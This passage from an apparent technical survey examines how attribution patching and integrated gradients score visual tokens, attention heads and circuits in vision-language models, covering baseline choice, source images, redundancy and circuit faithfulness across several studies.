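The large components recurred on most prompts, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the right one. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of those heads sent most of its attention to the sink at the start of the text. The neurons were far more task-specific but rarely recurred. RelP gave the same contrast between large components and neurons, but its circuits overlapped less with the AtP-IG circuits for the same task (Jaccard index 0.23) than two AtP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped with each other (0.56).

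These stability figures come from text models. If the pattern holds for images, a single head at a single visual token will probably behave like a neuron and seldom recur, especially since the same position shows different things in different photographs. Summing the signed scores of all the tokens on the bus gives a unit we can compare across image pairs. Background sinks may behave like the shared MLPs and score highly on every prompt. They would look stable in a bootstrap, so it helps to also score the same image pair with an unrelated question, such as one about the weather, and see which tokens score highly only when the question is about the bus.

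## How much do the scores depend on the baseline or the source image?

An IG map can change completely with the choice of baseline, even when the network, image and prediction stay the same. The baseline is meant to represent the absence of the features, but researchers have never agreed on which image does that. AtP uses a source image instead, and its scores depend just as heavily on that choice. But the source image serves a different purpose, so this dependence isn't necessarily a fault.

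### What a black baseline hides

Because IG multiplies by the distance from the baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero against a black baseline, whatever the network does with it. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied IG to Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. The IG map for a photograph of a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another color, pixels of that color get a score of zero instead.

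They also give a medical example. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk partly from blood sugar, and the baseline sets every input to zero. A blood sugar of zero is fatal, so it is a poor stand-in for a missing measurement. If a patient's blood sugar really were zero, IG would give it no credit for the prediction.

Sturmfels and colleagues then considered four alternatives to a constant color. One is the valid image farthest from the photograph, which turns dark values to the maximum and bright values to zero. It has no blind spot, but it resembles a photographic negative, so it still shows the object. A blurred copy removes detail, but smooth areas get little credit because blurring hardly changes them. The other two are an image of uniform noise and the photograph with Gaussian noise added. Either can match the photograph at some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines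 fixes this problem, but the scores then depend on the distribution the baselines come from. Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't be used to choose among them.

### A shift that the network ignores

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that some maps change even when a change to the input has no effect on the network. They trained a network on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancels this shift in its first layer. A first-layer neuron computes w·x + b. Adding a shift m to the input adds w·m, so the second network uses the bias b − w·m. The two networks have the same weights, predictions and gradients.

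The plain gradient maps were identical, as they should be. Gradient times input gave different maps because the pixel values it multiplies by had changed. A white stroke went from 1 to 0, so its scores became zero, while the black background went from 0 to −1 and could now receive nonzero scores. IG with an all-zero baseline also failed, since zero means white in the second version. IG passed when the baseline was the smallest pixel value in the data, because that value shifted with the images.

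This remedy works only if the shift is the same at every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkered pattern to every picture. In another test, they solved for a shift m that would make gradient times input equal to a drawing of a cat, and limited m to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The first layer again canceled the shift in both tests, but the IG maps showed the pattern or the cat with either baseline. This happens because the pictures are shifted and the baseline is not. If the baseline were shifted too, x − x′ would be unchanged, and so would the IG map.

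We can apply the same test to an activation inside a model. Suppose we add 10 to one activation on every input and adjust the next layer's bias to compensate. The patch direction δ is the difference between two runs of the same model, so the 10 cancels and the AtP score stays the same. AtP with a real source run therefore passes the test, which gradient times input fails. If we replace the activation with zero instead, the score can change, because zero is now 10 units lower relative to the activation's usual values. What zero means can also depend on preprocessing when the inputs are pixels. Software usually subtracts an average color before a picture enters a vision encoder, so an all-zero input is a grayish picture, not a black one.

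### The source image sets the question

Suppose an activation is 3 in the base run and M is linear in it with gradient 2. The credit of the activation is what it adds to M compared with the source run:

credit = 2 × (3 − source activation)

This is the AtP score with its sign reversed, since patching takes the credit away.

| Source image | Activation in the source run | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| A blank image | 0 | 6 |
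| A second photograph | 3 | 0 |
| A third photograph | 4 | −2 |

The same activation counts as helpful, irrelevant or harmful depending on the source image. M is linear, so AtP has no approximation error here and exact patching gives the same three results. Comparing the two methods can reveal saturation but not a badly chosen source image, because both use the same δ.

The baseline is a problem for people who read saliency maps, because they usually want to know which pixels mattered regardless of any comparison. In patching, the comparison with the source image is part of what the score measures. A token on a wheel of the red bus gets almost no credit if the source image shows the same bus in blue, because the wheel looks the same in both photographs. The token may get a lot if the source image shows the same street without a bus, because the wheel helps the model to recognize that there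 is a bus. Both scores can be correct, so reporting that the model ignores the wheels would be a mistake unless the report also names the source image.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found the same dependence in real attention heads, using text. Zhang and Nanda studied name identification in GPT-2 Small with sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. They first changed only the second "John" and patched one head at a time. This missed most of the three heads that earlier research had found to copy the right name into the answer. When they instead changed the first mentions of both names, almost every technique they tried found all three. They suggest that different changes trace different information through the model, such as which name is repeated or what the names are.

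This does not excuse all variation. Using one photograph of a blue bus as the source instead of another is meant to test the same thing, so if the two give very different scores, the variation is as much of a problem as it is in IG. Scoring the same image against both is a simple way to check for this.

### Noise, paired photographs, edits and blanks

Multimodal studies use several kinds of contrasting input. For the red bus, they ask different questions:

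| Contrasting input | Question | Is it a normal input? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Gaussian noise on the visual tokens | What restores the answer after the picture's information has been destroyed? | No |
| Another photograph that differs in one concept | What separates this scene from that one, including accidental differences? | Yes |
| The same photograph with one region edited | What carries the color of this bus? | Mostly, though editing can leave artifacts |
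| A black or gray image | What does this picture add to an empty one? | Rarely |
| A zero or mean embedding | What does this token add to a fixed vector? | Generally no |

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* adds noise to the visual tokens with three times the standard deviation of the clean tokens. The noise has nine times their variance, so it accounts for 90% of the variance of the noisy tokens. If the clean tokens' average is small compared with their spread, a noisy token is about 3.2 times as long as the original and has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with it. The decoder's normalization removes the extra length, but the token's direction remains mostly random.

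In earlier tests on text, Zhang and Nanda compared noise of the same relative size with swapping key words for related ones, such as one landmark for another. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, the peak effect of the middle MLP layers in GPT-2 XL was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. On the name task, the two methods identified different heads. The name-copying heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the right name, and after a swap they kept this pattern with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

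Zhang and Nanda concluded that noise probably breaks the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. They called their evidence for this tentative, and their models had at most 6 billion parameters. They found arithmetic tasks where swaps gave the sharper peak. They said explicitly that they were not calling the results from noise illusory, but some multimodal papers now cite them as having shown that those results are illusory.

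The dual-pathway study is partly protected against this problem. It compared each component's effect on questions the model answered correctly with its effect on questions where the model reported an object that wasn't there. Both groups received the same kind of noise, so a distortion common to both can't explain a difference between them. In a separate test, the experimenters scaled down the outputs of the suspected components on ordinary images. This reduced hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. So the components probably matter, although the size of each one's patching effect may still depend on the noise.

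With such noise, AtP would also take its gradient at a state the model never reaches on real pictures, because the noisy run is the base run in this design. Using the clean run as the base would avoid this problem, but δ would be just as long.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) replaced noise with pairs of real photographs, using dataset labels to choose pairs that differ in one concept, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP, an older model that receives image information through cross-attention. Only the last MLP layer had a clear effect when noise was used, but the early and middle layers also had one when photograph pairs were used.

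Golovanevsky and colleagues called noise unreliable partly because earlier studies had found that middle layers were important. That is a weak argument, since a method can match expectations and still be wrong. They also got a similar pattern in BLIP from images that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had edited to change one concept. This is a better argument, because two different ways of producing natural-looking images gave similar results, while noise gave a different one.

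The photographs in a pair can also have different backgrounds. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that this does little harm because image encoders recognize objects in many settings. That argument is plausible for the text positions they patched, such as the word "puppy" in the question, but much weaker for individual visual tokens. If the puppy is on the left of its photograph and the goat is on the right of the other, patching a token on the puppy replaces it with a token of grass from the goat's photograph. An AtP map would then mix the effect of changing the animal with the effect of changing its position.

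*V-SEAM*, by Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), avoids most of these accidental differences by editing a single region. GPT-4o proposes a change, such as red to green, then one program outlines the region and another repaints it. Wang and colleagues checked the results by hand and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or altered something else. δ should therefore be small outside the region, apart from any effects of the edit that the encoder spreads across the image.

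They also kept only cases where the model answered correctly on the original image and wrongly on the edited one, which guarantees that there is an effect to trace. This filter removes cases where, for example, the model still says a fire engine is red after the editor has painted it green, because fire engines usually are red. The remaining cases show where information travels when the model relies on the pixels, but not how often it relies on them.

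With a blank image as the baseline, the scores measure the contribution of the whole picture. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies IG to the first layer of the language model, with a black image as the visual baseline and padding in place of the user's text. It then takes the absolute value of every token's score and reports the image's share and the text's share of the total. These shares depend on both baselines, so using a gray image instead of a black one, or a neutral sentence instead of padding, could shift credit between the image and the text without any change in the model.

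The mean embedding, an average over many visual tokens, keeps what the tokens share and cancels what differs between them. For example, the tokens (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the mean (3, 0). Normalization turns the first number into 0.6 for either token and into 1 for the mean. The decoder therefore receives a vector in which the shared part is stronger than in any real token, so the mean is not necessarily a more neutral baseline than black.

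*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which applies AtP directly to visual tokens, uses a corruption meant to avoid such extremes. It preserves the statistics of the visual tokens at the decoder's input and suppresses what is specific to the image. This should keep the vectors in a more ordinary range, although tokens with the right statistics can still match no possible picture. The paper treats the difference between the two runs at later layers as the effect of the image's visual content. That interpretation suits questions about the image as a whole, but the scores don't measure what would happen if the bus were blue.

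None of these studies compares AtP maps of the same visual tokens across several source images, so it is still unclear how much the maps vary in practice.

### Pictures of different sizes

Patching needs a source-run activation for every base-run activation. In text, Zhang and Nanda ensured this by replacing words only with others that had the same number of tokens. With pictures, LLaVA-1.5 always produces the same number of visual tokens, but Qwen2.5-VL's number varies with the picture's size. The 1,008×1,008 picture from the earlier example gives 1,296 tokens, and one of 1,008×756 pixels gives 972. If the two are paired, 324 of the larger picture's visual tokens have no counterpart in the smaller one, and every word of the question comes 324 tokens later in the larger picture's run.

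Software will usually stop with an error if the two pictures have different numbers of tokens. But a landscape picture of 1,008×756 pixels and a portrait picture of 756×1,008 both give 972 tokens, so the patch runs without an error. The landscape picture has 36 tokens per row and the portrait picture has 27. Counting along the rows, token 500 is near the right edge of row 14 in the landscape picture and in the middle of row 19 in the portrait picture. The scores would be based on a comparison of unrelated parts of the two scenes.

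Resizing both pictures to the same height and width gives them the same number of tokens, but it may distort one of them. Cropping can remove something relevant, and padding adds blank areas that may affect the model. Even pictures of equal size can be misaligned. If a camera movement shifts the picture by 28 pixels, every object is one token away from its position in the other picture, and δ is large wherever neighboring tokens differ. Using an edited copy of the base image avoids these problems.

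### Blended embeddings and the baseline in GrAInS

In the edge-scoring version of AtP-IG that Li and Subramani describe, the points between the two runs are mixtures of the two inputs, which for a multimodal model are blended embeddings. The vector halfway between a red-bus token and a blue-bus token is generally not the one the encoder would produce for a purple bus, because the encoder isn't linear. If the two photographs are unrelated, every token becomes a mixture of two scenes. Mixing can also shorten the vectors. If two token vectors have a length of 10 and are at right angles, their midpoint has a length of about 7.1.

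Blending the pixels would at least give the encoder a picture, though it would show two images overlaid. With a black baseline, the blends are dimmed copies of the photograph, which look fairly natural. But Sturmfels and colleagues found that the classifier's output rose quickly and then flattened while the picture was still dark, so most of the IG score came from the darkest copies, which are the least like ordinary photographs.

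If only one activation moves, unrealistic points on the path don't spoil the result, because AtP-IG still approaches the exact effect with enough steps. But when all the tokens move together, the gradients along the path decide how the tokens share the total. Let M = x²y, with both inputs going from 0 to 1:

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit for x | Credit for y |
|---|---|---|
| Both change together | ⅔ | ⅓ |
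| x changes first | 0 | 1 |
| y changes first | 1 | 0 |

The total is always 1, but setting either input back to 0 on its own lowers M by 1, so none of the three rows gives both single-input effects. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) chooses a path that changes the least important pixels first. In its example of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot than the straight path did. For visual tokens, a different path would also redistribute the credit, but it wouldn't turn the shares into exact effects.

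Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) apply IG to visual and text tokens together in *GrAInS*, a method for steering a model's behavior. They score each token by its effect on the difference in log-probability between a preferred answer and a worse one. They then replace the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens with the baseline, record how the model's activations change, and use those changes to build a steering vector. The method therefore uses the baseline both to compute the scores and to replace tokens.

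The paper describes the baseline only as a neutral input, "e.g., zero or masked token embedding", and doesn't specify which one it used for visual tokens. It used five steps along the path from the baseline to the input for LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and ten for Gemma-3-12B. If the baseline is the zero embedding, five steps may be far too few. For example, if a token is (3, 4) and M is its first number after normalization, then M is 0.6. Shrinking the token toward zero doesn't change its direction, so M stays at 0.6 until the token is almost zero, and then falls to 0. Gradients taken at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the token's length all miss this drop, so the token's total score is zero even though removing it lowers M by 0.6. In a real model, the scores would probably miss only part of the effect, because the decoder also keeps an unnormalized copy of each token in the residual stream.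 Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output would show how much they miss.

The choice of baseline could also affect how the scores are split between image and text. Nguyen and colleagues found that visual tokens made up more than 80% of the top-scoring tokens in 26% of their examples from a safety dataset, and less than 20% in another 31%. Longer vectors are farther from a zero baseline, so if visual tokens have longer vectors than text tokens at the decoder's input, this gives them an advantage unrelated to the question.

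GrAInS does improve the models. It reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate from 0.523 to 0.473 on one benchmark, and steering with both kinds of token worked better than steering with either alone. But the comparison with randomly chosen tokens used a text model, and none of the experiments varied the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues list the choice of baseline as a limitation because it can affect which tokens score highly and how precise the steering vectors are.

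## Can one visual token be scored on its own?

AtP scores one visual token at a time, but people usually want to know whether a whole region, such as the bus, matters. When several tokens carry the same evidence, replacing one of them may change nothing, as in attention self-repair. An AtP map can therefore be correct for each token and still suggest that the model ignores the bus.

### Two tokens with the same evidence

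Suppose two visual tokens both show that the bus is red. Let a₁ and a₂ equal 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run, and let

M = a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂

M is 1 if at least one token shows the red and 0 if neither does. Replacing either token alone leaves M at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0. The derivative is 1 − a₂ with respect to a₁ and 1 − a₁ with respect to a₂, so both derivatives are 0 when a₁ and a₂ are 1. AtP therefore gives each token a score of 0, which matches the exact effect of replacing that token alone. But the scores add up to 0, while replacing both tokens has an exact effect of −1.

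If we swap the runs, both activations start at 0 and both derivatives are 1. AtP correctly predicts that either token alone would raise M by 1, but the scores add up to 2, twice the joint effect. IG along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) averages derivatives that fall from 1 to 0, so each token gets ½. These scores add up to the joint effect, but replacing either token alone doesn't change M by ½ in either direction.

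Some questions have the opposite structure. To tell whether two buses have the same color, a model needs evidence from both, as in M = a₁a₂. The table gives the score sizes for both cases.

| Score for each token | Either token is enough | Both tokens are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one, starting with both at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Replace one, starting with both at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| IG along the joint path | ½ | ½ |
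| *Exact effect of replacing both together* | 1 | 1 |

AtP matches the exact effect in the top two rows because M is linear in each activation while the other stays fixed. The sum of the scores leaves out the interaction between the tokens:

joint effect = effect of a₁ + effect of a₂ + δ₁δ₂ × ∂²M/∂a₁∂a₂

For the two tokens on the red bus, this is −1 = 0 + 0 + (−1)(−1)(−1). A picture with 1,296 visual tokens has 839,160 such pairs, not counting larger groups. These interactions are unwanted in Zhang and Wang's correction for a single component, but an estimate for a whole region must include them.

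The gap widens when more tokens share the evidence. Suppose ten tokens show the bus, and each one halves the remaining distance between M and 1. With all ten in place, M is 0.999. Replacing one lowers M by 0.001, so the ten effects add up to about 1% of the joint effect. If we start from the source run instead, adding any one token raises M by 0.5, so the ten effects add up to five times the joint effect.

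Redundancy also means that the top-ranked tokens needn't form the best set. Suppose two tokens show the same red, and either alone would raise M by 1 from a degraded base run, while a third token carries separate evidence that would raise M by 0.8. The top two tokens together raise M by only 1, but either of them with the third raises it by 1.8. In Bhutani and colleagues' experiment on degraded pictures, a smaller set than the top-ranked 12 to 23 tokens might therefore have recovered as many answers.

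### Replacing all the image tokens

Measurements on real models show interactions between groups of tokens. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana, and paired each with a picture of the same object in its usual color. They ran nine models on the blue banana, replaced the residual vectors at one layer (layer 18 of 28 in their examples for Qwen2-VL-7B) with those from the yellow banana, and counted how many answers changed from the visible color to the usual one.

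Replacing the vectors at every position changed 60% to 84% of the answers, but replacing only the last position changed 0% to 1%. Later layers can copy the color from the image tokens again, so a patch at the last position doesn't last. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then replaced the image tokens and the text tokens separately. The table shows the number of changed answers out of 100 for four of the models:

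| Model | All tokens | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Across all nine models, patching only the text tokens changed 0% to 2% of the answers. In Qwen2-VL-7B it changed none, but patching the text and image tokens together changed 25 more answers than patching the image tokens alone. This contradicts Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that text tokens carry no causal information about the color. By layer 18, the model has probably copied some of the color information to the text positions, so either copy can preserve the answer "blue". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues themselves suggest that this model moves some visual information into text positions.

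However, counts of changed answers can't measure the strength of the interaction. If M starts at 3 and two patches lower it by 2.5 and 1, the answer changes only when both are applied, even though their effects are additive. The logit differences would show whether this happened.

The paper also concludes that the evidence is spread over many image tokens, but the experimenters always replaced all of them at once, so a few tokens on the banana might account for every changed answer. This is plausible because Bhutani and colleagues recovered answers with small sets of tokens, though they patched the vision encoder and asked different questions.

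### Many heads can carry the same information

Visual evidence also reaches the answer through many attention heads. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. For one head at a time, they replaced the keys and values for the image with averages over 100 other pictures, which stopped that head from passing image information to the text. For 80% of the photographs, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

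Small individual effects don't prove that heads are redundant. A hundred heads could each contribute 1% without duplicating one another. It is more informative to compare the sizes of two sets of heads, as Kim and colleagues did. The first was the smallest set of top-ranked heads that preserved more than 80% of the effect when they blocked all the others. The second was the smallest set they had to block to bring the effect below 20%. If a hundred heads made equal, additive contributions, each set would contain about 80 heads. In the experiment, the second set was much larger than the first, and the difference grew with the size of the model, as we would expect if the heads were redundant. With the two tokens on the red bus, keeping one preserves all of M, but we have to remove both to lower it.

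To score individual heads despite this, Kim and colleagues blocked a random 75% of the heads, measured the logit of the answer, and repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the logit from which heads were left unblocked, and used its coefficients as the heads' scores. For each of the ten models, the regression explained an average of 77% to 92% of the variation in the logit, including 82% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

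Blocking most of the heads makes it less likely that a backup is available. In the red bus example, suppose each token stays with probability ¼. A token contributes 1 if the other is absent and 0 if the other is present, so its average contribution is ¾. With half the tokens present, the average would be ½, and with nearly all present, it would be close to 0. A regression coefficient therefore depends on how much of the model the experimenters block. A good linear fit with 75% of the heads blocked doesn't show that the intact model is close to linear.

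Kim and colleagues applied the same regression to individual image tokens in LLaVA models. The important tokens were a sparse subset of those on the main object, plus a few in the background. The study intervened on the tokens themselves, but compared their importance with the object's position only qualitatively. The regression also uses a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero, which may explain part of the sparsity. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores correlated with attention weights at 0.70, but many tokens with high attention had little effect on the answer.

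The regression on heads took about 0.81 GPU-hours per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or roughly 160 GPU-hours for 200 photographs. Attribution patching (AtP) needs three passes per image pair instead of 10,000, so Kim and colleagues suggest it as a possible way to reduce the compute the analysis needs.

### What a faithful visual circuit validates

The most extensive test of gradient scores at visual tokens comes from a search for circuits. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) wanted to know why multimodal models do worse on a task when the information comes as a picture instead of text. They built five tasks, each with a text version and an image version: counting objects, two-number arithmetic, naming the color of an object from its position, recalling facts about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. In the counting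 task, the model sees either a list of words or a picture of the same objects. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

They scored every attention head and every MLP neuron in the decoder separately at each position. The source run was a random prompt from the same task with a different answer, so for the visual tasks it usually contained an entirely different picture. They used AtP-IG with five points between the input embeddings of the two runs, took the absolute value of each score and averaged over prompts. They found the circuits on 75% of the prompts and tested them on the remaining 25%.

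AtP-IG handles redundant evidence better than plain AtP because all the inputs move together along its path. In the red-bus example, plain AtP gives both tokens 0 in the base run. The five points that Nikankin and colleagues used lie at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way from the source run to the base run. The derivative averages 0.4 across these points, close to the IG value of ½. The redundant tokens therefore stay in the ranking, though their scores no longer estimate the effect of replacing one of them.

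The circuit consisted of the highest-scoring components. To test it, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with source-run activations and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

faithfulness = (M with only the circuit intact − M with everything replaced) / (M of the full model − M with everything replaced)

Suppose M is 5 in the full model, −5 with everything replaced and 3 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 8/10, or 80%. They kept the smallest circuit whose average faithfulness exceeded 80%. This table gives its size as a percentage of all components, with the text version of the task before the arrow and the image version after it:

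| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 5 → 8 | 7 → 20 | 5 → 20 |
| Arithmetic | 1 → 3 | 6 → 7 | 2 → 5 |
| Color by position | 2 → 8 | 5 → 20 | 2 → 7 |
| Factual recall | 2 → 8 | 5 → 20 | 5 → 20 |
| Sentiment | 2 → 10 | 20 → 20 | 10 → 20 |

The paper gives the average circuit size as 7% for text and 15% for images, but the individual circuit sizes average about 5% and 13%. Either way, the image circuits were two to three times as large. Seven of the 15 image circuits are exactly 20%, and none is between 10% and 20%. Although the paper describes testing sizes in steps of 1%, this gap suggests that the steps were coarser in that range and that some circuits could have been smaller.

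Passing the test on new prompts is evidence that the scores find useful components at visual tokens, because the chosen components together are enough to preserve most of the logit difference. It doesn't show that any individual score is right. With the two tokens on the red bus, a circuit containing either one has a faithfulness of 100%, so scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) can all lead to a circuit that passes. The absolute values also hide whether a token supports or opposes the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues didn't compare the individual scores with exact patching.

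They explain the larger image circuits by the larger number of image tokens, since a circuit needs components at many positions to cover the picture. This can't be the whole explanation if the total also counts every component once per position, as their definition implies. Doubling the number of positions would then double the total, so the circuit's percentage of the total would rise only if image positions needed a larger share of their components than other positions.

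Differences between pictures may matter more. The circuit has to use the same positions for every prompt, so if a banana is on the left of one picture and the right of another, the circuit must include components at both places. The arithmetic pictures avoid this because they always show the calculation in the center of a white background. The arithmetic circuits were the smallest image circuits in all three models, which fits this explanation, but arithmetic differs from the other tasks in many other ways.

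Redundancy could enlarge the circuits too. If ten tokens carry the same evidence, IG gives each a tenth of the credit, so a score cutoff tends to include all ten or none, even though one would be enough. Ranking errors would have a similar effect, because if an essential component is wrongly placed at the 15% mark, the circuit has to include everything ranked above it. Deleting parts of the finished circuit and retesting it would show how much of it is unnecessary, but not whether redundancy or ranking error caused the excess.

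Nikankin and colleagues used random circuits as a baseline when they compared the text and image circuits. They measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit, then adjusted for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes:

adjusted overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

The result was close to zero at the positions that hold the picture or its text version, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position. Another test swapped parts of the circuits between the two versions of a task, with random parts as the lower baseline. Swapping the parts at the question or the last position had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping those at the picture did as badly as using random parts.

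They don't describe using random circuits as a control for the 80% faithfulness test itself. That control matters when evidence is redundant. If any one of ten tokens is enough, a random selection that has a 20% chance of keeping each token will include at least one of them 89% of the time. A circuit also needs the right heads and neurons to carry the evidence to the answer, so a random circuit would probably do much worse, but its faithfulness is still worth measuring.

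The swaps also complicate the claim that the two versions use different components. If many components can do the same job, small differences in score may determine which ones enter each circuit. Nikankin and colleagues recognize that interchangeable parts indicate redundancy. Measuring the overlap between two image circuits from different prompts would show how much circuits differ within a single version, and Méloux and colleagues found considerable differences of that kind in text models.

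A separate experiment that doesn't score single tokens also supports the finding that the models process pictures differently from text. Nikankin and colleagues copied the vectors of all visual tokens from later layers back into earlier ones, where visual vectors are normally less similar to those for the matching text. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap to text. Both figures are for the best-performing choice of layers, so they may be somewhat optimistic. The same procedure gave a smaller gain on the text tasks in about 79% of cases, so extra computation is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

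The experiments took roughly 200 to 300 GPU-hours in total, including the search for 30 circuits and some studies left out of the paper. At the rate Kim and colleagues report, the head regression could be run on about 250 to 370 photographs in the same time, though the two groups used different GPUs.

### Testing patches in an empty context

One way to keep redundant tokens from hiding each other's effects is to test each token where the others contain no evidence. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, do this for vision transformers that classify photographs. For each patch, they run the classifier on a blank image, insert that patch's activations from the real photograph, and record the score for the class. They insert activations from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way through the network.

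In the red-bus example, this corresponds to starting from (0, 0), so each token gets a score of 1. The method can miss tokens that matter only in combination, as when M = a₁a₂ and both tokens get 0. The inserted activations also contain information from the rest of the photograph. This gives a patch more of its usual context than pasting its pixels into a blank image would, but a background patch can get credit for evidence that came from the object. Izadi and colleagues stop before the last third of the layers to limit this mixing.

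They compared the maps with gradient methods by revealing the highest-scoring parts of a blurred photograph and, separately, removing them from the original. This table shows the average class score during the first test minus that during the second, so higher is better:

| Method | ViT-L | CLIP-L | DINOv2-L | DeiT3-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| Gradient × input, combined over layers | −5.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 12.9 |
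| The same with LibraGrad's correction | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |

Activation patching did best on three of the four classifiers. LibraGrad's correction did better on DeiT3-L and was slightly ahead on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs (20.7 to 20.3). Inserting a 3×3 block of patches worked better than inserting a single patch on all four classifiers. This suggests that a single patch is too small a unit, although overlapping blocks also produce smoother maps, which may improve scores in these tests.

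Izadi and colleagues compute the whole map in little more than two forward passes by adding a separate classification token for each patch. Each token attends to that patch's real activations and to the blank activations everywhere else. A multimodal decoder has no classification token, so adapting the method would require a copy of the question for every visual token. With 1,296 visual tokens and a 20-token question, the copies would fill 25,920 text positions, about 20 times the length of the ordinary input. This would still take far less computation than 1,296 full passes, but Izadi and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

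### Shapley values and groups of regions

Shapley values average each region's contribution over the possible orders of adding the regions of a picture, so we don't have to choose between a full and an empty context. Either of the two tokens on the red bus is enough for the answer, so whichever is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, and each gets ½. If the model needed both tokens, the first would contribute 0 and the second 1, and each would still get ½. The scores divide the total fairly between the tokens, but we can't tell from them whether removing one token would change the answer.

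*Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, divides the picture into 12×12 = 144 patches. These have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, too many to compute Shapley values exactly. The researchers instead train a small two-layer network to predict the multimodal model's output from which patches are visible, and estimate the values from random samples. The method needs only the multimodal model's output probabilities, so it doesn't use the memory that a backward pass would require. But the estimated values describe the small network, so they also depend on how well it predicts the multimodal model's output when patches are missing.

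EAGLE, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, searches for sets of regions directly. It divides the picture into irregular regions of similar pixels, then repeatedly adds the region that most increases

F(S) = p(answer | only S visible) + 1 − p(answer | S hidden)

The first term is higher for regions that are enough for the answer, and the rest of the formula is higher for regions that the answer needs. Adding one of two regions raises the first term by 1 if either is enough alone, and raises the rest by 1 if both are necessary. The search therefore finds the region in both cases, whereas replacing a single token from one fixed starting point misses it in one of them.

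The heatmap is less reliable than the order in which the search finds the regions. EAGLE gives the first region a score of 0 and lowers the score at each later step by the change in F. Suppose two regions are interchangeable and a third is irrelevant. F rises from 0 to 1 with the first region, to 2 with the second, and stays at 2 with the third. The scores are 0, −1 and −1, so the heatmap doesn't distinguish the second useful region from the irrelevant one, even though the search found the useful one first.

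Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with two gradient-based methods, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, on Qwen2.5-VL. They measured the average probability of the model's caption while revealing the highest-scoring regions, where higher is better, and while removing them, where lower is better:

| Model and method | Revealing | Removing | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, EAGLE | 0.648 | 0.435 | 8.8 GB |
| 3B, LLaVA-CAM | 0.498 | 0.556 | 29.0 GB |
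| 3B, IGOS++ | 0.533 | 0.489 | 71.6 GB |
| 7B, EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 17.7 GB |
| 7B, LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 47.2 GB |
| 7B, IGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 | 96.9 GB |

The margins were smaller on questions about pictures. For the 3B model, EAGLE scored 0.805 when revealing regions, against 0.774 for LLaVA-CAM and 0.772 for IGOS++. These tests favor EAGLE because its search maximizes nearly the same quantities they measure. The comparison didn't include AtP, and it scored regions of pixels, not the activations of visual tokens.

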